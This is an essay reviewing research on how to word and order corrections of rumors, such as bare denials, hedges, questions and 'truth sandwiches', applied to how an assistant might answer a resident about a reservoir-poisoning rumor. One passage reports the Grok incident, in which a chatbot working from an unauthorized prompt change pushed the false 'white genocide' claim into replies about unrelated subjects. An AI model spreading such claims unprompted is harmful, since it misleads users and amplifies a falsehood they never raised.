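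Prike and colleagues suspect that readers were instead drawing an inference. People expect speakers to say things for a reason, a principle they take from the philosopher Paul Grice. A reader who learns out of nowhere that a table was not square may suppose there was some reason to think it was. They chose denials that pilot readers had not found odd, and saw no backfire in their first two experiments. They did not compare odd denials with ordinary ones, so their explanation remains a guess. But it fits the stadium result better than familiarity does, because all the denials in that experiment mentioned the false cause and only the suspicious ones seemed to backfire.

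The two explanations lead to different advice. If familiarity were the problem, an assistant should say as little as possible about the poison. If inference is the problem, it should explain why it is mentioning the poison, for instance by saying that a rumor is going round. A resident who reads only "the water was not poisoned" in an answer about valve repairs might well wonder what the town is hiding. None of these experiments tested a denial that explains why the rumor is being mentioned, though such a test would be easy and useful.

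Who issues the correction also matters. The city spokesperson had a motive to deny the stadium story, while an assistant usually has no stake in a town's reservoir. But users may suspect a motive when the rumor concerns the company that built the assistant, and Prike and colleagues point out that doubting a self-serving denial can be rational. In that situation, I expect outside evidence to help more than leaving the rumor out.

 

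### How stating the claim can help

The evidence so far suggests that stating a rumor does little harm. Evidence also suggests that stating it makes the correction work better for people who have already heard it.

In 2017 Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky had participants read stories that contained a false detail and later corrected it. Some corrections restated the detail in full, some alluded to it and some did not mention it. The false detail had the least influence on people's later reasoning when the correction restated it in full. The researchers suggested that people revise what they know when they have the old and new versions in mind together, because only then do they notice the conflict.

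Wellons and Wahlheim (2025), in *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections*, used eye tracking to look at this process more closely. They had 52 students rate the truth of headlines, some of them false. The students then read true headlines that corrected the false ones, in one of three formats:

- the true headline alone
- the true headline, with a label announcing a correction
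- the false headline again, labeled as false, followed by the labeled true headline

Finally, the students rated the original headlines again. Belief in the false headlines fell in every format, but it fell most when students had seen the false headline restated. Those students also had at least twice the odds of being certain that a correction had taken place, compared with the other formats. Adding only a label to the true headline had no reliable effect beyond that of the true headline alone.

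The eye movements suggest why. Students who had just reread the false headline looked sooner, but not more often overall, at the words that made the true one different. In the reservoir rumor, someone who has just read "poisoned" would look sooner at "valve", because they know which part of the story is in dispute.

Belief fell more when students remembered the correction. It fell by 1.33 standard deviations for headlines they were certain had been corrected, and by 0.43 for the rest. This is only a correlation, since students may have been more likely to remember corrections they found convincing. Restating the false headline also doubled the time students spent on each topic, which could account for some of the benefit. Students took the test immediately after the corrections.

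An earlier study that Wellons and Wahlheim describe tested people both immediately and after a week or a month. It compared showing the false headline labeled as false (roughly a retraction), the true headline alone (roughly a fact-only correction), and both together (roughly a refutation). Showing both reduced false beliefs the most. False beliefs increased again as people forgot the corrections, but they did not rise above their original level.

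*Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* (Kemp, Loaiza and colleagues, 2024) tested how repeating a false headline before correcting it affects memory. Younger and older adults saw false headlines once or three times, then read the true versions, and took a memory test one to three days later. After seeing a false headline three times, people were better at noticing that the true version contradicted it, and at remembering this later. But when they forgot the correction, they mistook the false headline for the true one more often than if they had seen it only once.

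In the first of their two experiments, these benefits and harms cancelled out for both older and younger adults, so Skurnik and colleagues' result looks less like a general rule about aging. The experiment also shows that the danger arises when a rumor is familiar and the person has forgotten its correction. An assistant can't control how often a user has heard a rumor, but it can make the correction easier to remember.

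In all these studies of restating and repeating a false claim, participants had encountered the claim before they read the correction. Restating it helps because it connects the correction to their memory of the claim. Someone who has never heard that the reservoir was poisoned has no such memory, so restating the rumor would not give them this benefit.

### When the user has stated the rumor

If a resident writes "I heard someone poisoned the reservoir, is that true?", the assistant should state the claim and deny it. The resident already knows the claim, so repeating it adds little familiarity, and it makes clear what the assistant is correcting. The same applies when a resident wants help with a letter of complaint and mentions the poisoning as a fact. If the assistant fixed the letter and only added a sentence about a valve, the resident would have to notice the contradiction without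 the help that restating the claim seems to give.

An assistant needs to state the rumor only once, as the 2020 handbook advises. A long reply that repeats it in every paragraph would be hard to defend on any of this evidence.

### When the rumor distorts what the user asked about

The choice is harder when a resident asks only "Why is the reservoir empty?" The resident may have heard the rumor that someone poisoned the water and be too embarrassed to repeat it, or may just have walked past and seen mud. Either way, the assistant should give the true reason, but it must also decide whether to add that nobody poisoned the water.

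A rough calculation helps. Let p be the chance that the user has already heard the rumor, b the amount by which a denial would lower its influence on someone who has, and c the amount by which it would raise it in someone who hasn't. The denial does more good than harm if

p × b > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (b + c).

In Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick's Experiment 2, people who had seen the false claims without a denial scored 5.51 on the inference questions after a week, and people who had also seen a denial scored 4.98, so b is 0.53. The most pessimistic value for c is 0.34, the backfire in Experiment 1. With these values, the denial is worth adding if p is above 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.53), or about 39 percent.

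That threshold is too low in one respect, because the resident will hear about the valve anyway. If the true account alone had half the denial's effect, b would fall to about 0.27 and the threshold would rise to about 56 percent. But the pessimistic value of c is probably much too high. Over all three experiments, newcomers who saw only the denial scored about the same as people who saw nothing, which makes c roughly zero and removes the threshold.

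Given these figures, fear of a backfire shouldn't decide whether an assistant states the rumor. The assistant can instead consider whether a denial would be useful. If the rumor is widespread in town, or if believing it would lead someone to do something harmful, a sentence about it is worth including. The resident may also hear the rumor next week, and Nibat and colleagues' fourth study suggests that an earlier "false" label would still help then. If the rumor is a post that hardly anyone has read, mentioning the valve is enough.

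Belief scores don't measure the effect Lakoff warned about, which is that denying an idea can still make people think in its terms. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick give the example of an official who says there are "no plans for a carbon tax" and may leave listeners thinking of climate policy as a matter of taxes. Similarly, a resident who asks about an empty reservoir and gets a paragraph correcting a rumor about poison might believe the correction but start thinking about whether the water is safe.

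### When the user never touched on it

If a resident asks when the town library opens, the assistant should not bring up the reservoir rumor. Nothing in the question would have prompted a denial, and it would have little lasting benefit for someone who has not heard the rumor. If the rumor accuses a named person, the denial could also harm that person.

Research on social media supports the same conclusion. Vraga and Bode (2025), in *Correcting What's True*, ran an experiment on health stories and concluded that people should not share a false story to debunk it, because audiences take sharing as endorsement. This concern applies less to a chat reply, since a user who reads "this is false" can hardly mistake it for endorsement. But people skim, and they may wonder why an assistant raised a subject they did not.

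Vraga and Bode also found that two replies debunking a story lowered belief in it equally whether the story was true or false. An assistant that volunteers denials therefore has to be right, since users may believe a mistaken denial just as readily as a correct one. Users who raise a claim themselves at least have some idea where it came from and can check it.

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. This is the best-known case of an assistant raising a disputed claim unprompted, though it was not an attempt at correction. The phrase refers to an alleged campaign to exterminate white South Africans, which a South African court had dismissed as imagined a few months earlier. Some replies called the claim highly debated, and others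 stated that Grok's creators had instructed it to accept the claim as real.

xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt behind Grok's replies on X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which broke the company's rules. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts (the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before any user's message) and to monitor its replies around the clock.

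The episode is weak evidence about denials, because many of the replies did not deny anything. Calling a false claim "highly debated" repeats it without saying it is false, so the main concern is the ordinary illusory truth effect. The episode is better evidence about how to write instructions. A developer might add a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to correct a rumor. Without a condition about relevance, that line could lead the assistant to mention the rumor to people who had asked about baseball, many of whom would be hearing it for the first time. A safer instruction would tell the assistant to correct the rumor only when a user states it or asks about something it distorts.

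## Wording the denial

An assistant could deny a rumor about poisoned water by saying "the water was not poisoned", "the water is safe" or "the poisoning story may not be accurate". These sentences make different claims, and people may remember them differently. Most of the research concerns the word "not", because a reader who forgets that word but remembers the rest of the sentence will remember the rumor instead of the denial.

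### Two ways to remember a "not"

*"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"* (Mayo, Schul and Burnstein, 2004) compares psychologists' two main accounts of how people store a sentence such as "Jim is not guilty". In the schema-plus-tag model, a reader first takes in the core idea, that Jim is guilty, and thinks of things that go with guilt. The reader then attaches a separate mental tag meaning "not", and can later forget the tag but remember Jim as guilty. (This is the "negation tag" behind Lewandowsky's worry about half-attentive listeners.) In the fusion model, the reader turns the whole sentence into "Jim is innocent" and thinks of things that go with innocence, so there is no separate tag to forget.

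Mayo and colleagues tested the two accounts by measuring which ideas the sentence brought to mind, because both accounts predict that people will understand what it means. Students read a description in Hebrew, such as "Tom is not a tidy person", then a sentence about Tom's behavior, and pressed a key to say whether the behavior fitted the description. After negated descriptions, they were quicker to reject behavior that didn't fit ("Tom's clothes are folded neatly in his closet") than to accept behavior that did ("Tom forgets where he left his car keys"). They had understood that Tom was untidy, but they seemed to be thinking about tidiness, as the schema-plus-tag model predicts.

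A second experiment, with 224 students, showed that the result depends on whether the denied trait has a ready opposite. Some traits do, as "warm" has "cold". For others, such as "responsible" or "romantic", over 80 percent of people in a pretest could think of no opposite or just put "not" in front. When a trait had a ready opposite, students responded faster to the behavior that fitted the denial, as the fusion model predicts. When it had none, the results followed the earlier pattern.

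Five minutes after the last judgment, the students took a surprise test in which they wrote down each description from memory.

| Description | Recalled with the right meaning | Recalled without the "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Negated, ready opposite ("not warm") | 83% | 14% |
| Negated, no ready opposite ("not responsible") | 62% | 38% |

Students correctly recalled the meaning of descriptions without a negation more than 90 percent of the time. They made the reverse mistake, adding a "not", for only 6 to 8 percent of these descriptions, so the errors in the table aren't just guesses by people who had forgotten everything. Students recalled about one in eight descriptions like "not warm" as "cold", which is harmless and is what fusion would produce.

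Half of the students saw "Tom is responsible" on a red background, which they knew meant "incorrect", instead of reading the word "not". This is somewhat like putting a "false" label on a rumor. For traits with no ready opposite, these students lost the negation 30 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for students who read the word. Readers may therefore be less likely to lose a separate verdict than a "not" inside the sentence. But Mayo and colleagues suspected that the unfamiliar color made people work harder, and a reader who has seen hundreds of "false" labels may not make the same effort.

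### What this means for a rumor

"Guilty" has an obvious opposite, but the key word in most rumors does not. If the reservoir's water was not poisoned, it might be clean or full of algae. If a mayor did not take a bribe, nothing in particular happened instead. Such denials seem closer to "not responsible" than to "not warm", so they should be easier to misremember. A writer can test the key word by asking a few people for its opposite. If they hesitate or answer "not poisoned", the denial needs something else to help readers remember it correctly.

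The writer could also assert the opposite without using "not". Nyhan (2008) reports a psychologist's advice to correct the myth that Saddam Hussein was behind the September 11 attacks by saying who was responsible and leaving Hussein out. The psychologist conceded that such a statement might not be entirely accurate, and that a denial or silence is sometimes the only real option. An assistant would have the same difficulty if it answered a rumor about poisoned water with "the water is safe", which also rules out lead and bacteria. That claim would be unsupported if the town had tested only for poisons.

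People may also hear "not stupid" as weaker than "clever." Mayo and colleagues point out that "Tom is not a stupid man" may mean that Tom is neither stupid nor especially clever. Similarly, "The water is not dangerous" could sound weaker than "The water is safe." In Mayo and colleagues' experiment, however, telling students to read "not" as meaning the opposite made no significant difference.

If a false rumor has an accurate opposite, it is better to state that opposite than to leave readers to work it out. *How the Consideration of Negative Stimuli Shapes Individuals' Preferences and Behavior* (Maimone, 2022) describes five field and laboratory experiments with 22,024 participants, some of them using advertisements. When a message contained an easily reversible word and people processed it as a negation, they thought for longer, felt less confident in their judgment and were less likely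 to act on the message.

### Denied things that people later remember as real

Maciuszek and Polczyk (2017), in *There was not, they did not*, tested whether people would forget a "not" and remember a denied object as present. They played students in Poland a recording of about a minute that described a newly built house, with lines such as "There is a living room in the house, but there is no porch." Each version described six objects as present and six as absent, and left out another six. The table gives the average number of objects in each group of six that students later reported as present.

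| Test | Said to be present | Denied | Never mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 5.1 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| A week later | 3.6 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

After a week, students wrongly remembered half of the denied objects as being in the house, about what they would get if they remembered that an object had been mentioned but guessed at random whether it was there. The gap between denied and unmentioned objects was widest for unusual things, such as a sauna or barbed wire, which nobody would otherwise have guessed were there.

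Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, and Prike and colleagues, found that people who had read only a denial were no more misled a week later than people who had read nothing. Different materials probably explain much of the difference between these results and Maciuszek and Polczyk's. A house with no porch is as believable as a house with one, so a listener who has forgotten the "no" has no other way to tell which is true. Someone who half remembers a poisoning story can still consider whether it is likely and whether anyone fell ill. Maciuszek and Polczyk also caution that mentioning an object might have the same effect as denying it, because no group in their study heard about a porch without learning whether the house had one.

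Denying a false detail about an object can also weaken memory of the object. In *If You Negate, You May Forget*, Mayo, Schul and Rosenthal (2014) showed 40 students an eight-minute video tour of an apartment and then asked about objects in it. A student who had seen a blue carpet might have to answer "no" to "The carpet in the bedroom was yellow" or "yes" to "The carpet in the bedroom was blue". Twenty minutes later, the students had forgotten the existence of 12.3 percent of the objects they had correctly answered "no" about, compared with 5.5 percent of those they had correctly answered "yes" about.

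A second experiment added a group that skipped the first round of questions. That group forgot 16.8 percent of the objects, compared with 5.3 percent after a "no" and 2.5 percent after a "yes". Saying "no" was therefore a less helpful reminder than saying "yes", but much better than no reminder.

The false colors did not replace the true ones in memory either. In a later experiment, students imagined a morning at university, answered "yes" or "no" to questions about its details, and then wrote down everything they could remember. Under 1 percent of the details they recalled matched the false version.

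This result doesn't easily fit a simple account in which people forget the "not" and remember the denied idea. Mayo and colleagues contrast it with a 1996 experiment by Fiedler and colleagues, who also used a film of an apartment. People in that experiment correctly said that certain objects had not been in the film, but 20 minutes later some of them thought they had seen those objects. Mayo and colleagues suggest that the results differ because someone who has seen a blue carpet can contrast it with the yellow one, while someone asked about an absent umbrella stand has seen nothing to contrast with it.

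A resident who reads only that nobody poisoned the reservoir is like the people who said there was no umbrella stand. Telling the resident about the valve gives them the equivalent of the blue carpet. This is only an analogy, because those people were all recalling things they had seen or imagined, and nobody was trying to persuade them of anything.

### Leaving the falsehood to speak for itself

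If readers can so easily lose the "not" in a denial, a writer might prefer to quote a silly rumor and trust them to recognize it as silly. Weil, Schul and Mayo (2019) tested a similar idea in *Correction of Evident Falsehood Requires Explicit Negation*. Participants read sentences that almost everyone knows to be false, such as "honey is made by butterflies", or the same sentences with a "not". Later they saw single words and rated from 1 (new) to 8 (old) whether each had appeared before. "Butterflies" had appeared and "bees" had not, so a high rating for "bees" suggests that the participant thought of bees while reading.

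The last and largest of the five experiments tested both words with the same 448 people:

- "Butterflies" averaged 5.55 after the false sentence and 5.33 after the denial.
- "Bees" averaged 3.94 after the false sentence and 4.06 after the denial.

The denial left the false idea slightly weaker in memory and the true one slightly stronger. Both differences were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation for the false word and a tenth for the true one. In the first experiment, in which people only checked whether the words of each sentence were in order, the denial did not reliably affect memory for the true word. People were no more likely to think they had seen "bees" after the false sentences than after a neutral sentence about honey and nectar. They knew the sentence was wrong but showed no sign of having thought of the right answer.

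Weil and colleagues suggest that an explicit "not" works as an instruction to update what one knows. If so, an assistant should not rely on irony or the absurdity of a rumor. "Apparently a supervillain has been at the reservoir" may amuse the resident, but it lacks an explicit "not".

Even after the denial, however, people remembered "butterflies" better than "bees", which is unsurprising because they had read the first word and had to think of the second. A writer could remove this difference by including the true word, as in "Honey is made by bees, not butterflies." Weil and colleagues did not test that sentence, and their participants already knew that bees make honey. The resident does not know about the valve and cannot supply that fact mentally, so the case for naming it is stronger than in the honey experiments.

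### Direct and hedged denials

Writers often soften a correction to avoid giving offense. This might make people more willing to listen, but a hedge can also make the corrector sound unsure. In *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021) showed corrections to 2,228 people who had said they would share a false story. Each correction was either direct or hedged, with either a simple or a detailed explanation. Neither the hedging nor the level of detail made much difference to whether people said they would reply, or to whether they accepted or resisted the correction. People who scored higher on analytic and open-minded thinking accepted it more, whatever its style.

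The experiment was large enough that, if half the participants saw each style, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about d = 0.12 in any outcome measured for everyone. An assistant therefore has little reason to hedge in the hope of being better received. But how people respond to a correction is different from what they believe a week later. When Nibat and colleagues measured belief, "disputed" lowered it much less than "false" did. The two results are compatible because a reader can respond politely to a hedged correction but remember only vaguely that somebody disagrees.

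An assistant can soften its tone without softening its verdict. "I can see why people are worried, but the water was not poisoned" is gentle but still definite. "The poisoning story may not be accurate" weakens the verdict, because it leaves open whether the water was poisoned.

### "False", "no evidence" and "not confirmed"

People often treat these phrases as stronger and weaker versions of the same denial, but each makes a different claim about the world:

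- "The rumor is false" is a claim about the water. It is wrong if anyone did poison the reservoir.
- "There is no evidence that anyone poisoned the water" is a claim about what people have found. It can be accurate even if the rumor is true.
- "Nobody has confirmed that the water was poisoned" is a claim about what some authority has said so far. It is accurate of every true story in the hour before the announcement.

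How much "no evidence" should reassure the resident depends on whether anybody looked. Let p be the chance of poisoning before a check, and q the chance that the check would detect poison if it were there. If the check finds nothing, the remaining chance is

p × (1 − q) / (1 − p × q).

Suppose p is 5 percent. If a laboratory test that detects poison 99 percent of the time finds none, the chance of poisoning falls to about 0.05 percent, or one in 1,900. If someone glances at the water and sees nothing wrong, and a glance might detect poison 10 percent of the time, the chance falls only to 4.5 percent. "No evidence" fits both cases, so an assistant that uses the phrase should also name the check. "The town tested the water and found no poison" is only three words longer than "there is no evidence of poisoning" and gives the resident much more information.

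In the reservoir case, the water passed its tests and the town had another reason for draining it, so "false" is accurate. "Not confirmed" would be true but misleading, because it suggests confirmation might still come. If nobody had tested the water, it would be just as bad for an assistant to call the rumor false to make the denial more memorable, because the assistant would be making that up.

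### Putting the rumor as a question

Fact-checking websites often phrase the rumor as a question in their headlines, such as "Was the reservoir poisoned?" One reason to do so is that a question does not assert anything. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), in *"Questioning" the truth effect*, tested whether repetition makes a claim seem truer when people see it as a question. They showed obscure trivia, such as "The largest lithium deposits in the world are located in Bolivia", as statements to some people and as questions to others. In the third experiment, everyone saw a mixture of the two.

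| Experiment | Participants | Effect of repeating a statement (d) | Effect of repeating a question (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 325 | 1.04 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 235 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

Questions reduced the effect of repetition in every experiment. The remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero in the first experiment, but not in the two larger ones. In the second experiment, some people saw questions first and then judged plain statements, and they benefited about as much as those who saw questions throughout. This order is more realistic, since a resident who reads a question in a chat may later hear a neighbor assert the same thing. Mattavelli and colleagues think that a question may prompt people to consider other answers, such as Australia for the lithium.

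These experiments show that an unanswered question increases belief, though less than an unanswered assertion does. An assistant normally has an answer, but none of the experiments tested a question followed by "No". There is little reason to expect the question mark to help much more than the "No" does.

### Denials about named people

Questions seem less harmless when they are about a person. In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed people newspaper headlines linking someone to wrongdoing, worded as an assertion, a question or a denial. Readers who saw the question thought almost as badly of the person as those who saw the assertion. The denial also made readers think worse of the person than a neutral headline did, though by less.

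Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) offered the explanation in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* that listeners take a leading question about someone as evidence for what it implies, much as Prike and colleagues suspected that readers look for a reason behind an unprompted denial. A University of Exeter study similarly found that news articles and broadcasts that merely implied suspicious connections, for example by quoting people who question a company's motives, could lead people to believe false information, according to *Innuendo alone can fuel conspiracy theories, research shows* (2018).

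These results don't contradict those of Mattavelli and colleagues, because people are unlikely to suspect a hidden reason for a question about lithium in Bolivia, but "Did the mayor take a bribe?" sounds as though somebody has information about a bribe.

A denial about a person also tends to lack a ready opposite. Ruth Mayo, the psychologist behind the experiments on "not guilty", gave the example of a man who says he did not harass a woman: "I associate the idea of harassment with this person" (quoted in Weigel, 2007, *Hit or Myth*). It is unclear whether such associations outlast a good correction. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues describe the evidence on retracted claims about people as mixed. One set of four experiments found no lasting effect on impressions, but the way they measured impressions may have hidden one. Nibat and colleagues' results for companies were less encouraging,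 since correcting a false story restored people's beliefs much more than their liking for the brand.

The denial headline in Wegner's study did harm compared with a neutral headline. But a user who asks whether the mayor took a bribe has already heard the accusation, so the better comparison is with the headline that asserted the link, which did more damage than the denial. The assistant should answer the user plainly but should not use the accusation as a heading phrased as a question.

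When a court has acquitted someone, an assistant should say so, as in "A court acquitted her in March." This wording is accurate and specific, and because it is affirmative, it has no "not" for readers to forget. The assistant should not call her "innocent" just because the word is easy to remember. An acquittal means the court found that the prosecution did not prove its case, which is narrower than finding that she is innocent.

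### Five replies to the resident

Suppose the resident asks whether someone poisoned the reservoir. The assistant could word its reply in any of these ways:

| Wording | Reply | Likely result | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare "not" | "The water was not poisoned." | Lowers belief at first, then fades; little risk of a backfire | Fairly sure |
| Affirmative opposite | "The water is safe." | Easy to remember, but may not dislodge the rumor | Unsure about belief |
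| Denial plus replacement | "The water was not poisoned. The town drained the reservoir to replace a valve." | Lowers belief most and lasts longest | Fairly sure of the ranking, unsure of the margin |
| Hedge | "The poisoning story may not be accurate." | Lowers belief less than a plain denial | Moderately sure |
| Question | "Was the water poisoned? The town says it was replacing a valve." | Adds little to belief, but leaves the resident to work out the answer | Unsure |

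The prediction for a denial that only adds "not" is based on experiments that measured belief, which matter more here than those that measured memory for words. From the word-memory results alone, one might expect more than a third of residents to end up remembering that the reservoir was poisoned. The belief experiments point to a milder outcome, in which the denial's benefit wears off and people believe the rumor about as much as they did before.

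The affirmative opposite has the strongest support from memory research but the weakest from research on rumors. Students in the 2004 experiment recalled affirmative descriptions very well, but they had not already heard that the opposite was true. A resident who has heard the poison rumor may remember "the water is safe" alongside it without noticing that the two conflict. Wellons and Wahlheim's readers had a similar difficulty when they saw only the true headline.

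There are several reasons to pair the denial with a replacement. The "not" tells the resident what to revise, and the valve fills the gap in the story, as the lighter fluid did in the warehouse-fire experiment. The valve also gives the resident something true to remember if they forget the "not". No experiment has compared all five replies, so the size of the advantage is a guess. It could be small for a resident who never found the rumor plausible.

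Even if the hedge worked as well as the others, it would be a poor choice here because it understates what the assistant knows. The question can easily be fixed by adding "No" after the question mark. The result is a plain denial preceded by a question that the resident has just asked and does not need to read again.

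## Choosing what to include and in what order

Psychologists have a good explanation for why a replacement such as the valve strengthens a denial, and some evidence about how much detail to add. The order of the parts seems to matter much less. Researchers who compared the orders directly found only small and inconsistent differences, although guides had told writers for years to lead with the truth.

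### Why a bare retraction leaves a gap

As in the warehouse-fire experiment, a retraction that gives no other cause leaves the event unexplained. In an example from First Draft's *The psychology of misinformation*, a firefighter says that the broken Molotov cocktail beside a burning house didn't start the fire, but doesn't say what did. Similarly, a resident who reads only that the poisoning rumor is false still has only the rumor to offer when a neighbor asks why the reservoir is empty.

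Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert tested this account in 1994 with stories like the one about the warehouse fire. Readers who got the correction immediately relied on the false detail as often as those who got it later in the story. This didn't fit an older idea that people fail to go back and undo the conclusions they drew before the correction arrived. If that were the reason, an early correction should have worked better, because readers would have had less to undo. Giving readers another plausible cause reduced the influence of the false one more than simply negating it did.

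Estimates of how much influence misinformation keeps after a correction vary. Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017), in *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, write that a simple retraction typically only halves the number of times people refer to the false detail. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky's 2020 meta-analysis of 32 studies, with 6,527 participants, found that corrections on average left only a small effect (a correlation of −0.05, or about d = 0.1). Corrections worked better when they were coherent, as the gap explanation predicts, and worse when people had met the misinformation several times or when the correction was delayed. The effect of delay seems to contradict Johnson and Seifert, but their late corrections came only slightly later in the same story.

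Results also depend on how researchers ask their questions. In one experiment in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, 166 people answered closed questions about a story. Those who had read the false detail and its correction did not refer to the detail significantly more than those who had read only the correction. Open questions require people to come up with a cause themselves, which may make the difference between the groups more noticeable.

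Some rumors don't explain a particular event, so correcting them leaves no gap for another cause to fill. The claim that listening to Mozart raises a child's IQ is one example. A correction can still explain why the claim is wrong. Swire and colleagues mention that the original study neither tested infants nor measured IQ, and that a popular book misrepresented the findings.

In the reservoir case, an assistant can give both a reason and a replacement, and the resident needs both. The water tests show that the rumor is false, but only the valve explains why the reservoir is empty. The resident still needs the test results because a town could also replace a valve in a poisoned reservoir. If nobody knows why the town drained it, the assistant should say so and rely on the tests, because inventing a cause would start another rumor.

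### How much explanation a correction needs

Swire and colleagues tested whether a fuller explanation makes a correction last. They asked 93 students to rate 20 myths, such as that liars give themselves away through physical signs, and 20 true statements from 0 to 10. After each rating, the students read either a brief explanation, which only identified the statement as a myth or a fact, or a detailed one, which added three or four sentences. For a myth, these covered why it was wrong or where it came from.

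The students answered further questions immediately, half an hour later or a week later. Some questions measured belief indirectly, such as what percentage of lies FBI detectives can catch just by looking for physical signs.

Detailed explanations changed beliefs slightly more than brief ones. On the indirect questions, their advantage was greatest after a week. A second experiment with 109 people aged 50 to 87 added a three-week delay, and again detail helped most after a long wait. Belief in the myths gradually rose again after both kinds of explanation, but the students believed only one of the 20 myths more after a week than they had before the correction. That myth was that cancer screening is greatly beneficial, and average belief in it rose from 5.04 to 5.33 after a brief retraction.

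Swire and colleagues think that extra details make it easier to recall that the claim was false. The details can't have helped by filling a causal gap, because the detailed retractions did not offer an alternative cause. Both explanations can be true, and they support including different things in a correction. Mentioning the valve fills the gap, and giving a few specifics about the water tests makes it easier to remember that the rumor was false.

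However, the brief explanations repeated the claim twice after students had rated it, while the detailed ones repeated it in full only once, so some of the advantage of detail could come from less repetition. Detail may also help the oldest participants less. After the longer delays, detailed retractions held up better than brief ones among people aged 50 to 64 but not among those 65 and over, though this comparison involved only 54 people.

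Martel and colleagues found little benefit from detail, but they measured people's immediate response to a correction, not their beliefs weeks later. The extra detail need not be a story. *You don't have to tell a story!* (Ecker, Butler and Hamby, 2020) compared narrative corrections with plain ones and found the narrative ones no more effective.

Three or four sentences to the resident would be about as long as the detailed explanations in these experiments, which provide no evidence for writing a page about reservoir maintenance.

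### Affirming a fact instead of retracting a myth

Swire and colleagues found in both of their experiments that belief in the true statements held steady for a week, while belief in the myths gradually rose again. They propose that familiarity and memory of the verdict support each other for a fact but conflict for a myth.

If this is right, an assistant might do better to state what is true than to deny what is false. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of replacing "the claim that people only use 10% of their brain is false" with "people use all of their brain". The new sentence corrects the same mistake without making the myth more familiar.

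There are two reasons for doubt. First, the myths were better known than the facts to begin with. In a pilot study, the myths averaged 4.46 out of 5 for whether people had heard them before, and the facts averaged 3.39. People may have gone back to believing the myths because they had heard them for years, in which case rewording one correction would not help much. Second, between one and three weeks, belief in the facts fell about as much as belief in the myths rose. Familiarity alone doesn't explain that, because a familiar fact should still seem true.

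The better test is to correct the same myth both ways and compare the results, as Swire-Thompson and colleagues did in 2021.

### The reasons for each order

Writers who state the myth have to decide where to put it. Those who favor putting the fact first base their case partly on primacy, the tendency to remember best what comes first. For instance, people forming an impression of someone give more weight to what they learn early. Supporters also argue that the opening frames the rest, so a resident who already knows about the valve will read the poisoning story as a mistake about the valve.

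One argument for stating the myth before the correction is recency: people tend to remember best what comes last. Swire-Thompson and colleagues describe an experiment on Instagram posts about climate change in which people held fewer misperceptions when the correction came after the myth than before it. Stating the myth first also brings it to mind just before the fact contradicts it, which should help people notice the conflict, much as restating a false headline did for the students in Wellons and Wahlheim's study.

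Fact-only corrections avoid making the myth more familiar. They may also be less confusing when a text covers several claims. The flu-vaccine flyer mixed three facts with three myths, so its readers had to remember which was which. Readers of the facts-only version had just three true statements to remember.

The truth sandwich puts facts at the beginning and end, to benefit from both primacy and recency, and the myth in the middle, where people should remember it least.

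### Four experiments on order

Swire-Thompson and colleagues' first experiment used a representative sample of 588 Americans. They read an article in which scientists argued about the causes of global warming, and then a correction of about 560 words in one of three formats. They answered questions immediately afterwards.

| Measure | Myth-first | Fact-first | Fact-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of climate beliefs (1 to 5) | 3.54 | 3.64 | 3.50 |
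| Estimated share of climate scientists who agree that humans cause warming | 76.7% | 88.7% | 88.1% |
| Estimated human contribution to warming | 57.7 | 64.0 | 61.8 |

The middle row is the main evidence for putting the fact first, since the differences in the first and last rows were not significant. The correct figure in the text was 97 percent, and the fact-first group's average answer was 12 points closer to it than the myth-first group's, a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. But this result comes from a single question. The myth-first group's answers were also much more spread out, with a standard deviation of 31 points against 21, so a minority of very low answers may have pulled its average down.

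Swire-Thompson and colleagues suggest another explanation: leading with the fact helps when it is short, surprising and easy to remember, like "97 percent". "They were replacing a valve" is also short, though perhaps less striking.

The second experiment took place in an online course about climate science denial. For each of four lectures, 1,002 students saw the same videos with either the myth or the fact first. Their knowledge scores rose from 4.31 to 4.56 out of 5, and the order made no detectable difference. The high starting scores left little room for a difference to appear.

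The last two experiments used shorter corrections, of about 65 words, on topics such as alcohol, hypnotism and the brain. One of the myths was that alcohol promotes sleep:

- The myth-first version stated the claim, labeled it a myth and explained how alcohol disturbs sleep.
- The fact-first version gave the same explanation and then said it was a myth that alcohol promotes sleep.
- The fact-only version stated that alcohol adversely affects sleep, labeled this a fact and gave the same explanation.

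In the third experiment, 99 online workers answered questions immediately after reading. Every format left them believing the myths less than they believed myths on a topic they hadn't read about, and none differed significantly from the myth-first version. The results were just over twice as probable if format made no difference as if it made one, which is only weak evidence that the formats are equally effective.

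The fourth experiment tested 197 students after one or three weeks. This time, myth-first corrections lowered belief more than fact-first ones. The results were 3.6 times as probable if the two orders differed than if they did not, and the ratio was 4.2 for the indirect questions. Fact-only corrections did about as well as myth-first ones, so stating only the fact gave no extra protection over three weeks.

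The differences between formats were tiny compared with the effect of correcting at all. On a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, the largest difference between formats in the fourth experiment was 0.02. When the comparison also included the topic that students had read nothing about, the figure rose to 0.28.

The myth-first version may have done better because the short fact-first version ended with the myth. The last thing students read was that alcohol promotes sleep, with the word "myth" in front of it. A truth sandwich also starts with the fact, but it ends by repeating the fact. The fourth experiment is therefore better evidence against ending with the rumor than against starting with the truth.

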